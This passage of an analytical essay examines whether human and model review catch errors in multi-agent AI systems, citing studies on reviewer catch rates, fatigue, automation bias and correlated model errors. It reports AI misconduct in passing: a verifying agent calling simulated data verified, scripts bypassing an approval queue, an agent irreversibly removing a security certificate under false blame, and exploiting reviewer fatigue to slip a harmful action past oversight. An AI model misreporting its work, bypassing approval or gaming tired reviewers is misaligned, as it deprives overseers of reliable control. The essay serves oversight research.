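The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some technologies make accidents "normal", meaning that they follow from how the system is built. The first of two dimensions he distinguished, interactive complexity, is the degree to which parts affect one another in ways that the operators did not plan and cannot readily see. The second, tight coupling, means little slack between events, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can interrupt it.

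A system can have either property without the other. If the filing chain mails its reports automatically, it is tightly coupled but not very complex, because a false figure reaches subscribers within minutes along a route an engineer can draw. The AI Village was complex but loosely coupled. The imaginary list spread by routes nobody had planned, but the agents worked two hours a day and mainly wasted time. Perrow worried most about systems with both properties. According to the summary of his theory in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), minor failures in these systems can interact and lead to catastrophe even though the individual components appear to work as intended.

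Complexity determines whether a reviewer can understand what is happening, and coupling determines whether she has time to act. Holding every output for an hour gives her time without making the system any clearer, while removing a loop makes it clearer but may still leave her only seconds. Perrow thought the two also call for opposite kinds of management, because complex systems need people close to the fault who are free to improvise, and tightly coupled systems need fixed responses that everyone carries out at once.

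*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* uses "strong coupling" differently from Perrow, to describe agents that are too close and too similar, so that bad behaviour spreads faster among them. In Perrow's scheme, similarity is separate from coupling, since two identical agents with no channel between them are not coupled.

Perrow's claim that such accidents are unavoidable is open to dispute. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers, which have long avoided catastrophe in conditions where he would expect it. His categories also aren't enough to predict what a particular set of models will do. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), applying the theory to AI deployments requires an account of the actual interactions.

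Perrow also noted that safety devices can add to complexity, and human review can too. A reviewer might correct the growth rate in a draft but leave the old rate in the table the draft is based on. The editor could then find the mismatch and change the draft back to match the table.

### Why the number of models says little

Critics can reply that many multi-model systems have few of these properties. In the customer-service systems that Reid and colleagues found, the routing agent passes on the whole original context with each query, sometimes with a structured form. This leaves little room for misunderstanding or for behaviour that nobody designed.

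A form also makes testing easier because it limits what one model can pass to the next, which free text does not. If a form has five fields with three permitted values each, there are only 3⁵ = 243 ways to fill it in, and an engineer can test the next model on all of them. Fields for amounts or dates allow more combinations, but a program can still enforce a range.

How the models are connected matters more than how many there are. If four models can all write to one another, messages can circulate among them in 20 different loops, counting only loops that visit each model at most once. With ten models there are more than 1.1 million. A pipeline has no loops, however many models it contains. These counts don't measure risk, because most of the possible loops would never carry any traffic. A ten-model pipeline with fixed forms can easily be more predictable than two agents that keep rewriting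 each other's text, and two very simple programs were enough to produce the book's price.

Interaction also accounts for only some of the failures in multi-agent systems. Reid and colleagues cite an empirical study in which roughly one in three failures came from miscoordination between agents. Even that share includes cases where an agent acted against its own stated reasoning, which an agent can also do when working alone.

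A fixed workflow is predictable, but it handles unusual cases badly. It also may not stay fixed. Reid and colleagues point out that a firm may build a system for human customers and later find that some of them send agents instead. Without changing any code, the firm then has a multi-agent system that it never tested.

A firm that can't predict a run can still restrict how far it goes with a time limit or a price ceiling, because neither requires knowing what the agents would do next. The Indian Express reported in 2026 on Dorothy Chang, an investor who opened a chatroom for 14 agents. She gave them 30 minutes and banned links because she thought people understand very little about how agents behave in groups.

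The number of models therefore can't by itself justify more human review. If the firm adds a proofreading model to its four-model pipeline, it gains one handoff that it can test in the usual way. If it instead lets the existing four models read and write shared notes, it adds no models, but someone will have to check how those notes change over many runs.

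## How many errors human reviewers catch

The third premise of the argument for more review is that people catch errors that models miss. Experiments on people checking AI agents' work are recent and small. In one of the more careful experiments, reviewers caught about half of the errors they were shown. Whether catching an error changes anything depends on how the firm has set up the review.

### What a review needs in order to change an outcome

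To catch an error, a reviewer needs evidence that could reveal it, enough time and knowledge to judge it, the authority to stop the work, and a chance to decide before the harm is done. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a similar list, taken from a framework by Sterz and colleagues. That list also requires the reviewer to intend to look for the risk in question and to be free to exercise judgement. She isn't free to do so if her queue is so long that she has to accept work by default. The framework isn't based on an experiment, but it is hard to see how a review could work without these conditions.

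Failures at each step reduce the number of errors that review stops. Suppose 100 reports with a false figure reach reviewers. The reviewers have the filing open beside 80 of them, notice the error in half of those, and reject all 40. If the system holds back nine in ten of the rejected reports, review stops 36 of the original 100. Multiplying these shares doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each share is calculated only from the reports that met the previous condition.

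Jarmak found something close to a system that ignores rejections. It had a queue to hold decisions that an agent was not allowed to make alone, but an audit showed that some scripts carried on past the queue when a required component was missing. Having an approval step therefore did not ensure that actions went through it.

According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), human review is not a meaningful control if it happens after the consequential change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It changed its account name to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A reviewer asked to approve the name change could have quickly refused it, but one who arrived at the end would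 have found the account still misnamed and a long record of waiting.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers did little monitoring while an agent worked, and that review after it had finished was the most visible form of oversight. For code, review at that point is often early enough, because a change usually doesn't affect users until someone merges it.

### Three studies of people checking one agent

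*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent or take over from it. Even so, adding a pizza to an online order went wrong in one of nine attempts, collecting recipes in five of ten, and calculating the saving from annual aquarium passes in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but all three still got the wrong answer.

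Participants also found the record long and repetitive, so the second study gave them shorter summaries of finished tasks and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. They caught 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a text whose citations opened the relevant screenshots, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used different questions for each format, with only two wrong answers per format, so the questions may explain part of the difference.

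The participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers suggest that the format mattered too. Many wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the process, but an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still read the price from the wrong row.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the requirements and assumptions into the full record and linked each one to the passage or screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser to redo the task. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported accuracy and average confidence scores.

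| | Old display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that the new interface had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Participants caught the same number of errors as before, and the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. They caught errors about 41 seconds faster, but with 13 cases on each side, this difference could be chance.

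More worryingly, participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface. It put a green tick beside every requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the higher confidence.

The catch rate of 54 per cent is probably higher than these people would achieve in their everyday work. They knew their job was to find mistakes, and several said they wouldn't normally make such an effort. On the other hand, the researchers made the tasks hard to check by preferring questions that couldn't be answered from a single screenshot.

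### Defects that pass the automatic checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied whether people recognise when an agent's work needs a closer look. Thirty-six participants completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Each participant received some correct code, some with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and some with a silent defect that passed them. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and typed, their physiological signals, and how confident they felt.

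Participants readily identified faulty code when a check had failed. They often missed silent defects, which caused no check to fail, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

Suppose an agent writes a program that averages a shop's monthly sales but skips months with no sales instead of counting them as zero. The program gives the right average for a year with sales in every month, so a generic check would miss the error. The reviewer will find it only if she thinks to test a year that includes a month with no sales.

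This is a problem for the third premise, which depends on people catching errors that automatic checks miss. In this experiment, reviewers did best when an automatic check had already alerted them. Reviewers may still be useful after an alert, not to find the error but because somebody has to work out what the failure means and what to do about it.

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some had deliberately stopped checking work that didn't matter much, while others realised only later that they had stopped. One said that discovering an invented citation "snapped me out of it". If people usually notice that they have stopped checking because something visibly fails, defects that cause no visible failure won't alert them.

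### What changes with several agents

Both experiments involved a single agent. When several agents work together, the error is often further from the place where a reviewer looks. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and record where the error entered each run and what happened to it. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the error entered a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67 per cent of the run later.

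In 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), the record contained evidence against the error that a reviewer could have found before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In one run, a verifying agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

Yet by the same analysis, human review would have reached the error in only 31 runs (33 per cent), while an independent model reading the evidence the agents had left unused would have reached it in 70 (74 per cent). A language model produced these figures by judging safeguards that were not in place. No people took part in the runs, nobody repeated them with a reviewer, and Wang and colleagues report no measure of agreement with human annotators. The 33 per cent therefore doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch, but it suggests that many errors in these systems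 lie where a human reviewer would not be looking.

A handoff can also remove the signs a reviewer depends on, as in the filing chain. If the aquarium agent had passed only its total to a second agent, the reviewer would have seen an ordinary number, with no sign that it included a guessed youth price. Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with such a chain, so how far the catch rate would fall is unknown.

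### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues review research that found it depends on trust, workload and the system's reliability. People also become complacent about reliable machines and watch them less closely. One interviewee examined the agent's work at first, then handed over the whole task once satisfied that it was doing well.

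The bias varies with circumstances. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with a task when checking was easier or when more was at stake. Jarmak also cites an experiment with 199 participants in which Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance with "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think about a problem before or while they receive the machine's advice. For example, a reviewer might have to estimate revenue growth herself before seeing the report. Explaining the machine's advice did not reduce over-reliance in the same experiment.

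Telling people where the work came from can also help. Tang and colleagues, whose study Jarmak also describes, observed 28 developers who were poor at recognising machine-written code. When the researchers told them which code was machine-written, they searched and verified more and repaired it better, but their mental workload was higher. If nearly all of a firm's code is labelled as machine-written, developers may soon stop paying attention to the label.

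Even reviewers who don't trust the machine at all can miss errors because errors are rare. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of bags, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described this low-prevalence effect in 2005. After seeing many bags without a weapon, people become more willing to answer that there isn't one.

Reading a report differs from searching an image, so the effect may not be the same size. But if a similar effect occurs, the catch rate of 54 per cent is too optimistic for most firms. Half of the answers in that study were wrong, and a reviewer at a firm where one report in a hundred is wrong has far less reason to expect an error.

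Better models can make reviewers worse at catching errors, because reviewers see errors less often. Suppose a firm cuts the share of wrong reports from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and its reviewers' catch rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent as a result. The share of reports that go out wrong falls from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The firm is still better off, but the share would have fallen to 0.2 per cent if reviewers had still caught 80 per cent of errors.

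Rarity causes a second difficulty when a program decides which cases a person sees, because most of the cases it flags may be false alarms. Jarmak also calls this a prevalence effect, but it follows from arithmetic and would occur even if the reviewer were perfectly alert. Suppose a program flags 90 per cent of wrong reports and 5 per cent of correct ones. Out of 10,000 reports, of which 100 are wrong, it flags 90 wrong reports and 495 correct ones. Errors make up 15 per cent of what the reviewer reads instead of 1 per cent, which should make them easier to catch. But about five in six flags are false alarms, and the reviewer may learn to dismiss the flags.

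### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks what happens when reviewing itself wears the reviewer out. The paper models an imaginary reviewer whose reliability *r* depends on the number of cases *ℓ* already sent to her and on her capacity *C*:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 cases catches every dangerous action among the first 25. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further case, to 60 per cent at the 45th and 20 per cent at the 65th, and stays at 20 per cent after that.

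Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying a program. Simple rules and a language model scored each action for risk. Actions above a chosen score went to the reviewer, and the rest proceeded automatically. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous, meaning they needed a person's approval or should not happen at all.

| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
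|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the system let through 42 per cent of the 83 dangerous actions (about 35) at the best escalation rate and 57 per cent (about 47) when it escalated everything.

This is a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve that Turan did not fit to real reviewers. Turan says the result follows from the assumption that reliability falls with load. The simulation shows that more review can make a system less safe if people tire in roughly this way, but it does not show that people tire this way.

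In the model, the best escalation rate sends the reviewer 80 actions, more than three times her capacity of 25. Even when exhausted, she catches one in five dangerous actions, so in this model sending her another dangerous action is always better than letting it through. Escalating everything adds 45 reviews, but they provide only as much attention as nine done while she is fresh. It does worse overall because safe actions take up some of her early reviews and push dangerous ones back in the queue.

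In the model, escalating the less risky actions too could do no harm if the reviewer saw the riskiest ones first. This is rarely possible with real agents, because their actions arrive one at a time and each is held until the reviewer answers.

Some of the model's assumptions are optimistic, such as that a fresh reviewer never misses anything. If she instead caught 54 per cent of dangerous actions, like the participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and fatigue reduced that rate in the same proportion, 69 per cent would get through at the best escalation rate and 77 per cent at full escalation. The model is also pessimistic in some ways, because the reviewer never takes a break or recovers, and two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, which no firm would tolerate from a working agent.

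An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one harmful action among routine ones. Turan simulates a cautious system that escalates 88 per cent of routine actions to a human reviewer. After 50 routine actions, the reviewer has checked 44 and misses the harmful one about 40 per cent of the time. If the system escalates only 26 per cent, the reviewer stays within her capacity of 25 checks until the attacker has sent almost a hundred routine actions. The attack still works eventually, but it takes about twice as many actions before it starts to.

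Counting the errors that reviewers catch also assumes that people agree on what is dangerous. Turan had a language model label actions while playing three different reviewers, and the "pragmatic" one called 87 of them safe while the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. Real people differ too. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that this was good enough, but the researchers counted the result as wrong.

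### A firm that doubled its output

Field evidence at first seems to contradict the model. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before merging them. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

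Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of active developers also grew, so total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automatic review by AI tools rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

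Although these percentages fell, people reviewed more pull requests than before because the total grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people reviewed about 89 and commented on 39. By April 2026 there were 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and commented on 65. The number of pull requests that no person had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

Although reviewers were overloaded, the merge rate fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. If reviewers had let many more bad changes through, reverts would probably have increased. The researchers take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

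However, the company didn't test Turan's model. It responded to the load by having people review a smaller share of the changes, which is similar to the approach the model supports. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This looks more like a fixed amount of careful review than attention that declines with each additional case. That is uncertain, though, because someone who approves a change without commenting may have read every line and found nothing wrong.

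Flat revert rates are also weak evidence about how many errors reviewers catch. A bad change leads to a revert only if it gets past review, someone later notices the problem, and that person undoes the change instead of repairing it. If *e* is the share of changes with an error, *c* the catch rate and *n* the share of escaped errors that lead to a revert, the revert rate is

*e* × (1 − *c*) × *n*.

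Suppose 10 per cent of changes contain an error, reviewers catch 60 per cent of them, and developers later revert half of the rest, so the revert rate is 2 per cent. Now suppose that busier reviewers catch only 40 per cent, and that busier developers notice and revert only a third of the errors that reviewers miss. The revert rate is still 2 per cent, but the share of changes merged with an error has risen from 4 to 6 per cent.

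The rate would stay flat if the AI tools caught whatever people no longer caught, or if the dropped reviews had never caught much, and the data can't show which explanation is right. Bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests in the same estimate, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They found no rise in bug fixes relative to new features in the two weeks after an AI-written change, although this measure is coarse. They acknowledge that reverts miss some defects, as well as incidents and code that is merely hard to maintain.

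Other data suggest that reviews have become less thorough outside this company too, though they don't show how many errors got through. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People kept reviewing about 80 per cent of the pull requests without detectable AI use, but their comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of pull request. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no outside review or comment.

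To measure a catch rate, a firm has to know where the errors are. Jarmak suggests testing reviewers on planted defects and sampling cases that no monitor flagged. If the firm with the filing chain mixed 50 reports with planted errors into a month's work and its reviewers caught 30, it could estimate their catch rate at 60 per cent, give or take about 14 points. The planted errors would have to resemble the ones its models make, because reviewers who catch an operating margin of 400 per cent may still miss a wrong but plausible revenue of $540 million.

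## Whether models can check one another instead

A model can read every report the firm produces, at any hour and for far less than a reviewer costs. If the aim is to catch errors, the firm needs people only for those that models would miss, which are very few on some tasks. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, had four models check 300 synthetic credit memos against six written requirements. The best, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught 99.4 per cent of the 664 defects and raised no false alarms in 1,136 checks of correct passages. The people in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues caught 54 per cent of wrong answers, though their task was different and probably harder.

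Every defect in Liu's memos was a contradiction within the memo, such as a monthly income of 23,200 New Taiwan dollars in one place and 46,900 in another. The test included no omissions and no errors about outside facts. The false revenue of $540 million in the filing chain is an error about an outside fact, and a model can't detect it without the filing.

Model review works best when the reviewer has something to check against, such as the reference figures in *The Hallucination Snowball* or the tests that come with software. Reid and colleagues point out that checking a legal answer takes a qualified practitioner. Without a test or a source, a model reviewer has only its own judgement, which may fail on the same cases as the model it is checking.

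### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If they miss exactly the same cases, both miss 10 per cent and the second checker adds nothing. For two checkers with the same miss rate *p*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they coincide.

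Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three strong models from different companies. Each model judged which response was better in 400 pairs, and each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. With that correlation, the two checkers in the example would both miss about 6 per cent of errors. The second would catch only four in ten of the errors the first missed, instead of nine in ten.

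Voting doesn't solve the problem. Three independent judges who are each right 92 per cent of the time would reach the right majority verdict in about 98 per cent of cases, but these three reached it in 93.3 per cent.

Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

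9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Kohli's panel of nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, while its best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9.1 per cent of cases. These models date mainly from 2024 and 2025, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that newer, more accurate models share more of their errors.

### The same wrong answer

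Two models that are both wrong can still alert the firm to an error if their answers differ. If one extracts revenue of $540 million and the other $450 million, a program can detect the disagreement and escalate the case. This check misses the error when both models give the same wrong figure.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models to see how often two of them make the same mistake. Its best-known result is that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. That figure comes from 71 models answering questions with three wrong options each, where random wrong answers would agree 33 per cent of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, which is further above chance because most of those questions had ten options and random wrong answers would have agreed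 only 13 per cent of the time.

More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using a second checker from another company may therefore help little. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company.

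Kim, Garg and colleagues also show that when a model marks other models' answers against its own, it accepts the errors it shares with them and rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. As a result, it overrates weaker models and underrates stronger ones. If a firm uses an old, cheap model to check a new one, the old model will probably reject some of the new model's best work.

Some apparent errors are faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes questions on which all or nearly all of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer because the question was flawed. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10 per cent of the reference answers barely altered the correlation in their main group of judges. This is only partly reassuring, because flawed questions are specifically those on which good models agree with one another and disagree with the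 answer key, not a random selection.

### Two routes to false agreement

Models can agree on a wrong answer without communicating. They learn from much of the same text and go through similar training, so they may pick up the same misconceptions. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models agreed on wrong answers more often when they shared a developer or a base architecture, which fits this explanation. But nobody has isolated the cause. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models extra training as judges, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

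The other route is conformity, where a model abandons its own answer after seeing others' answers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, had 23 models answer questions alone and then again after being told that four other models agreed on a wrong answer. The models gave up 22.8 per cent of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice exam and 71.0 per cent on factual-recall questions. With only one wrong peer, which is closer to the case of one model reviewing another's work, the figures were 11.2 and 42.5 per cent.

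The model conformed most when it had no way to check the answer. On recall questions, it conformed 77.5 per cent of the time when the answer was a number and 59.8 per cent when it was a person's name. A reviewer that receives a revenue figure without the filing may therefore be likely to accept it.

Telling a model to stand firm also makes it less likely to accept a correction when it is wrong. With the best published method in the study, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers under pressure on the multiple-choice exam, but when they were wrong, they accepted 15.3 points fewer correct answers from others. Asking a model to work through the problem before answering improved both figures, but only in subjects where it could derive the answer. A reviewer that can't work out the answer can only be made to accept more or fewer answers from others, whether or not those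 answers are correct.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) argue in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that wrong peers do more harm than right peers do good. Four small models gave up 15.6 per cent of their correct answers when their six peers disagreed with one another, and 62.9 per cent when all six were wrong. The models corrected 32.7 per cent of their wrong answers when the peers disagreed, and 51.5 per cent when all six were right. However, the baseline already favoured the right answer, because three of the disagreeing peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong one. This makes the harm from wrong peers look larger and the benefit from right peers look smaller. The rates with unanimous peers, 62.9 and 51.5 per cent, are much closer to each other than the increases are. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder.

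Larger models may be better at resisting their peers' wrong answers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that small and medium models drop a wrong answer from their peers only when the peers giving it are close to being outnumbered, while large models conform less with each additional peer that gives the right answer. Hussain and Nielbo found no link between size and conformity, but more accurate models did conform less on the multiple-choice tests.

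A firm can easily prevent conformity by having each model answer before it sees the others' answers, but it then loses whatever discussion would have added. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) finds that whether discussion beats a simple vote depends on whether members voice their disagreement. Answering separately also doesn't correct errors the models already share.

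### Reviewers that reject too much

False agreement suggests that a model will be too lenient with its own work, but Tanveer (2026) found the opposite in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote solutions to 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and a reviewer accepted or rejected each one without seeing the reference answer. After a rejection, Gemini read the criticism and could revise its solution once. The first two columns of results show how many solutions each reviewer rejected.

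| Reviewer | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| Gemini itself | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52 |

As its own reviewer, Gemini caught the most errors but also rejected 18 of its correct solutions, or 35 per cent. This did little damage only because Gemini usually left those solutions unchanged. It changed three of the 18, and all three became wrong. If it had made all 18 wrong, it would have ended with 43 correct solutions, nine fewer than with no review.

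The reviewer from another family, gpt-oss-20b, caught fewer errors but was nearly always right when it rejected something. The 12 extra correct solutions are good evidence that model review can help even without a reference answer. Tanveer doesn't claim that this reviewer beats self-review on final accuracy, because a difference of six problems in a hundred could be chance.

Llama-3.1-8B can solve almost none of these problems. As a reviewer, it changed no final answers and doubled the number of tokens used. Tanveer describes this as falling below a capability floor, but the evidence for that floor comes from one weak model, which behaved differently when given a longer prompt. The paper's title is also stronger than the design supports, because the three reviewers differ in family as well as ability and the experiment can't separate the two.

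Which reviewer is better also depends on what happens after a rejection. If a person checked every rejected solution, self-review would send her 59 cases and leave seven wrong solutions undetected. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, she would see 28 cases, but 21 wrong solutions would go undetected. A reviewer that is poor at prompting automatic corrections could still be a good filter for a person with enough time to check the solutions it rejects.

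### Dividing the review among agents

Another way to strengthen model review is to give each reviewer less to do. Liu compared one agent that checked all six requirements with a team of three agents on the same model, each checking two. A third arrangement ran the single agent three times and flagged anything that at least one run flagged. Each cell below gives the share of defects caught, followed by the share of correct passages flagged.

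| Model | One agent | Team of three | One agent, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% / 16.0% | 73.3% / 25.4% | 85.4% / 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2% / 4.7% | 83.4% / 7.6% | 95.6% / 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5% / 1.3% | 87.7% / 2.5% | 92.9% / 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4% / 0.0% | 99.1% / 1.3% | 100.0% / 0.1% |

The team caught more defects on the three weaker models and raised more false alarms on all four. When Liu weighted misses and false alarms equally, accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. The team used more than twice as many tokens.

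Some of the false alarms came from dividing the work among agents. On Sonnet, the agent that checked statements of income flagged a sentence that correctly added a housing allowance, because another agent was responsible for that sentence and the first had never seen the requirement that covered it. When Liu showed each agent the other agents' requirements, Sonnet's false alarms fell from 1.3 to 0.3 per cent.

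Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common defects are. They affected 37 per cent of the checks in this test, far more than a firm would normally see. At a rate of 2 per cent, 1,000 checks would include 20 defects, and the Haiku team would catch about one more of them than the single agent but raise about 12 more false alarms. Liu notes that some of these alarms quote a sentence that is defective under another agent's requirement, so the real number of false alarms is probably lower.

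The repeated runs show that some misses are random. One run of Haiku missed 17.5 per cent of the defects, and three runs together missed 7.1 per cent. Three independent reviewers with the same miss rate as one run would together have missed only about 0.5 per cent, so many of the defects must be consistently hard for Haiku.

### When a false alarm destroys good work

A false alarm does more harm if an agent acts on it than if someone spends time dismissing it. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which an agent had correct work in front of it and then faced a false accusation that the work had caused a problem. The accusations came from messages, project files and other parts of the agent's surroundings, rather than specifically from model reviewers. The agent had evidence supporting its work but could not get the facts that would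 settle the matter.

Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5 per cent of runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1 per cent. In one run, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate even though it had identified that no replacement was available and that removal would disable secure connections.

The executor in Tanveer's experiment ignored most false criticism, perhaps because it could redo the mathematics. Mao and colleagues' agents had no such way to check, and their results fit Hussain and Nielbo's finding that models give way most when they can't check the answer.

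Mao and colleagues also tried a gate on two of the models. When an agent's record suggested it was accepting false blame or ignoring evidence, the gate blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed the action. The share of runs with damage fell from 41.9 to 10.8 per cent. But every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that refused to correct anything would have had a perfect score. The experiment can't show how many justified corrections the gate would have blocked.

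### What this leaves for people

A human reviewer can add more than a second model that misses fewer errors, if her misses differ from the first model's. In the two-checker example, a second model with a 10 per cent miss rate and a correlation of 0.56 between its misses and the first model's leaves 6 per cent of errors undetected. A person who misses 46 per cent, as in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, would leave 4.6 per cent (0.10 × 0.46) if her misses were independent of the first model's.

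A weak model of a different kind could in theory do as well. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, which were right about 66 per cent of the time. Treating the other 34 per cent as a miss rate gives a joint miss rate of about 4.4 per cent. But a checker that is wrong a third of the time would probably reject a lot of correct work, whereas the people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study rejected very little of it.

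The case for human reviewers assumes that their errors are independent of the models' errors, and this is its doubtful part. Kohli estimates that human panels have roughly twice as many independent votes as the model panel, but this measures how independent people are of one another, not of models. People and models can easily miss the same errors. For example, without the filing to check against, a revenue of $540 million looks just as plausible to a person as to a model.

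A person's errors are most likely to differ from a model's when she draws on information the model didn't have. She may know that the company sold a division in March, or she can call its finance department. If her only extra information is the filing, giving it to the model too would be cheaper. Where a program can test the work, her time may be better spent writing the tests. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate model judges are and which mistakes they share, and someone has to supply the right answers for that set.

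She adds least when she sees only a model's summary. Suppose the reviewing model overlooks the false 540 and its summary lists all the figures as matching the filing. However careful she is, she can't catch the error from that summary, so the firm would pay for her review without catching any more errors of this kind than the model catches alone.

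## How much to review

A review is worth paying for if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. It prevents a loss only when the case contains an error and the reviewer catches it. If *p* is the probability of an error, *c* the catch rate, *L* the loss from an error that gets through and *k* the cost of a review, a firm should review a case when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

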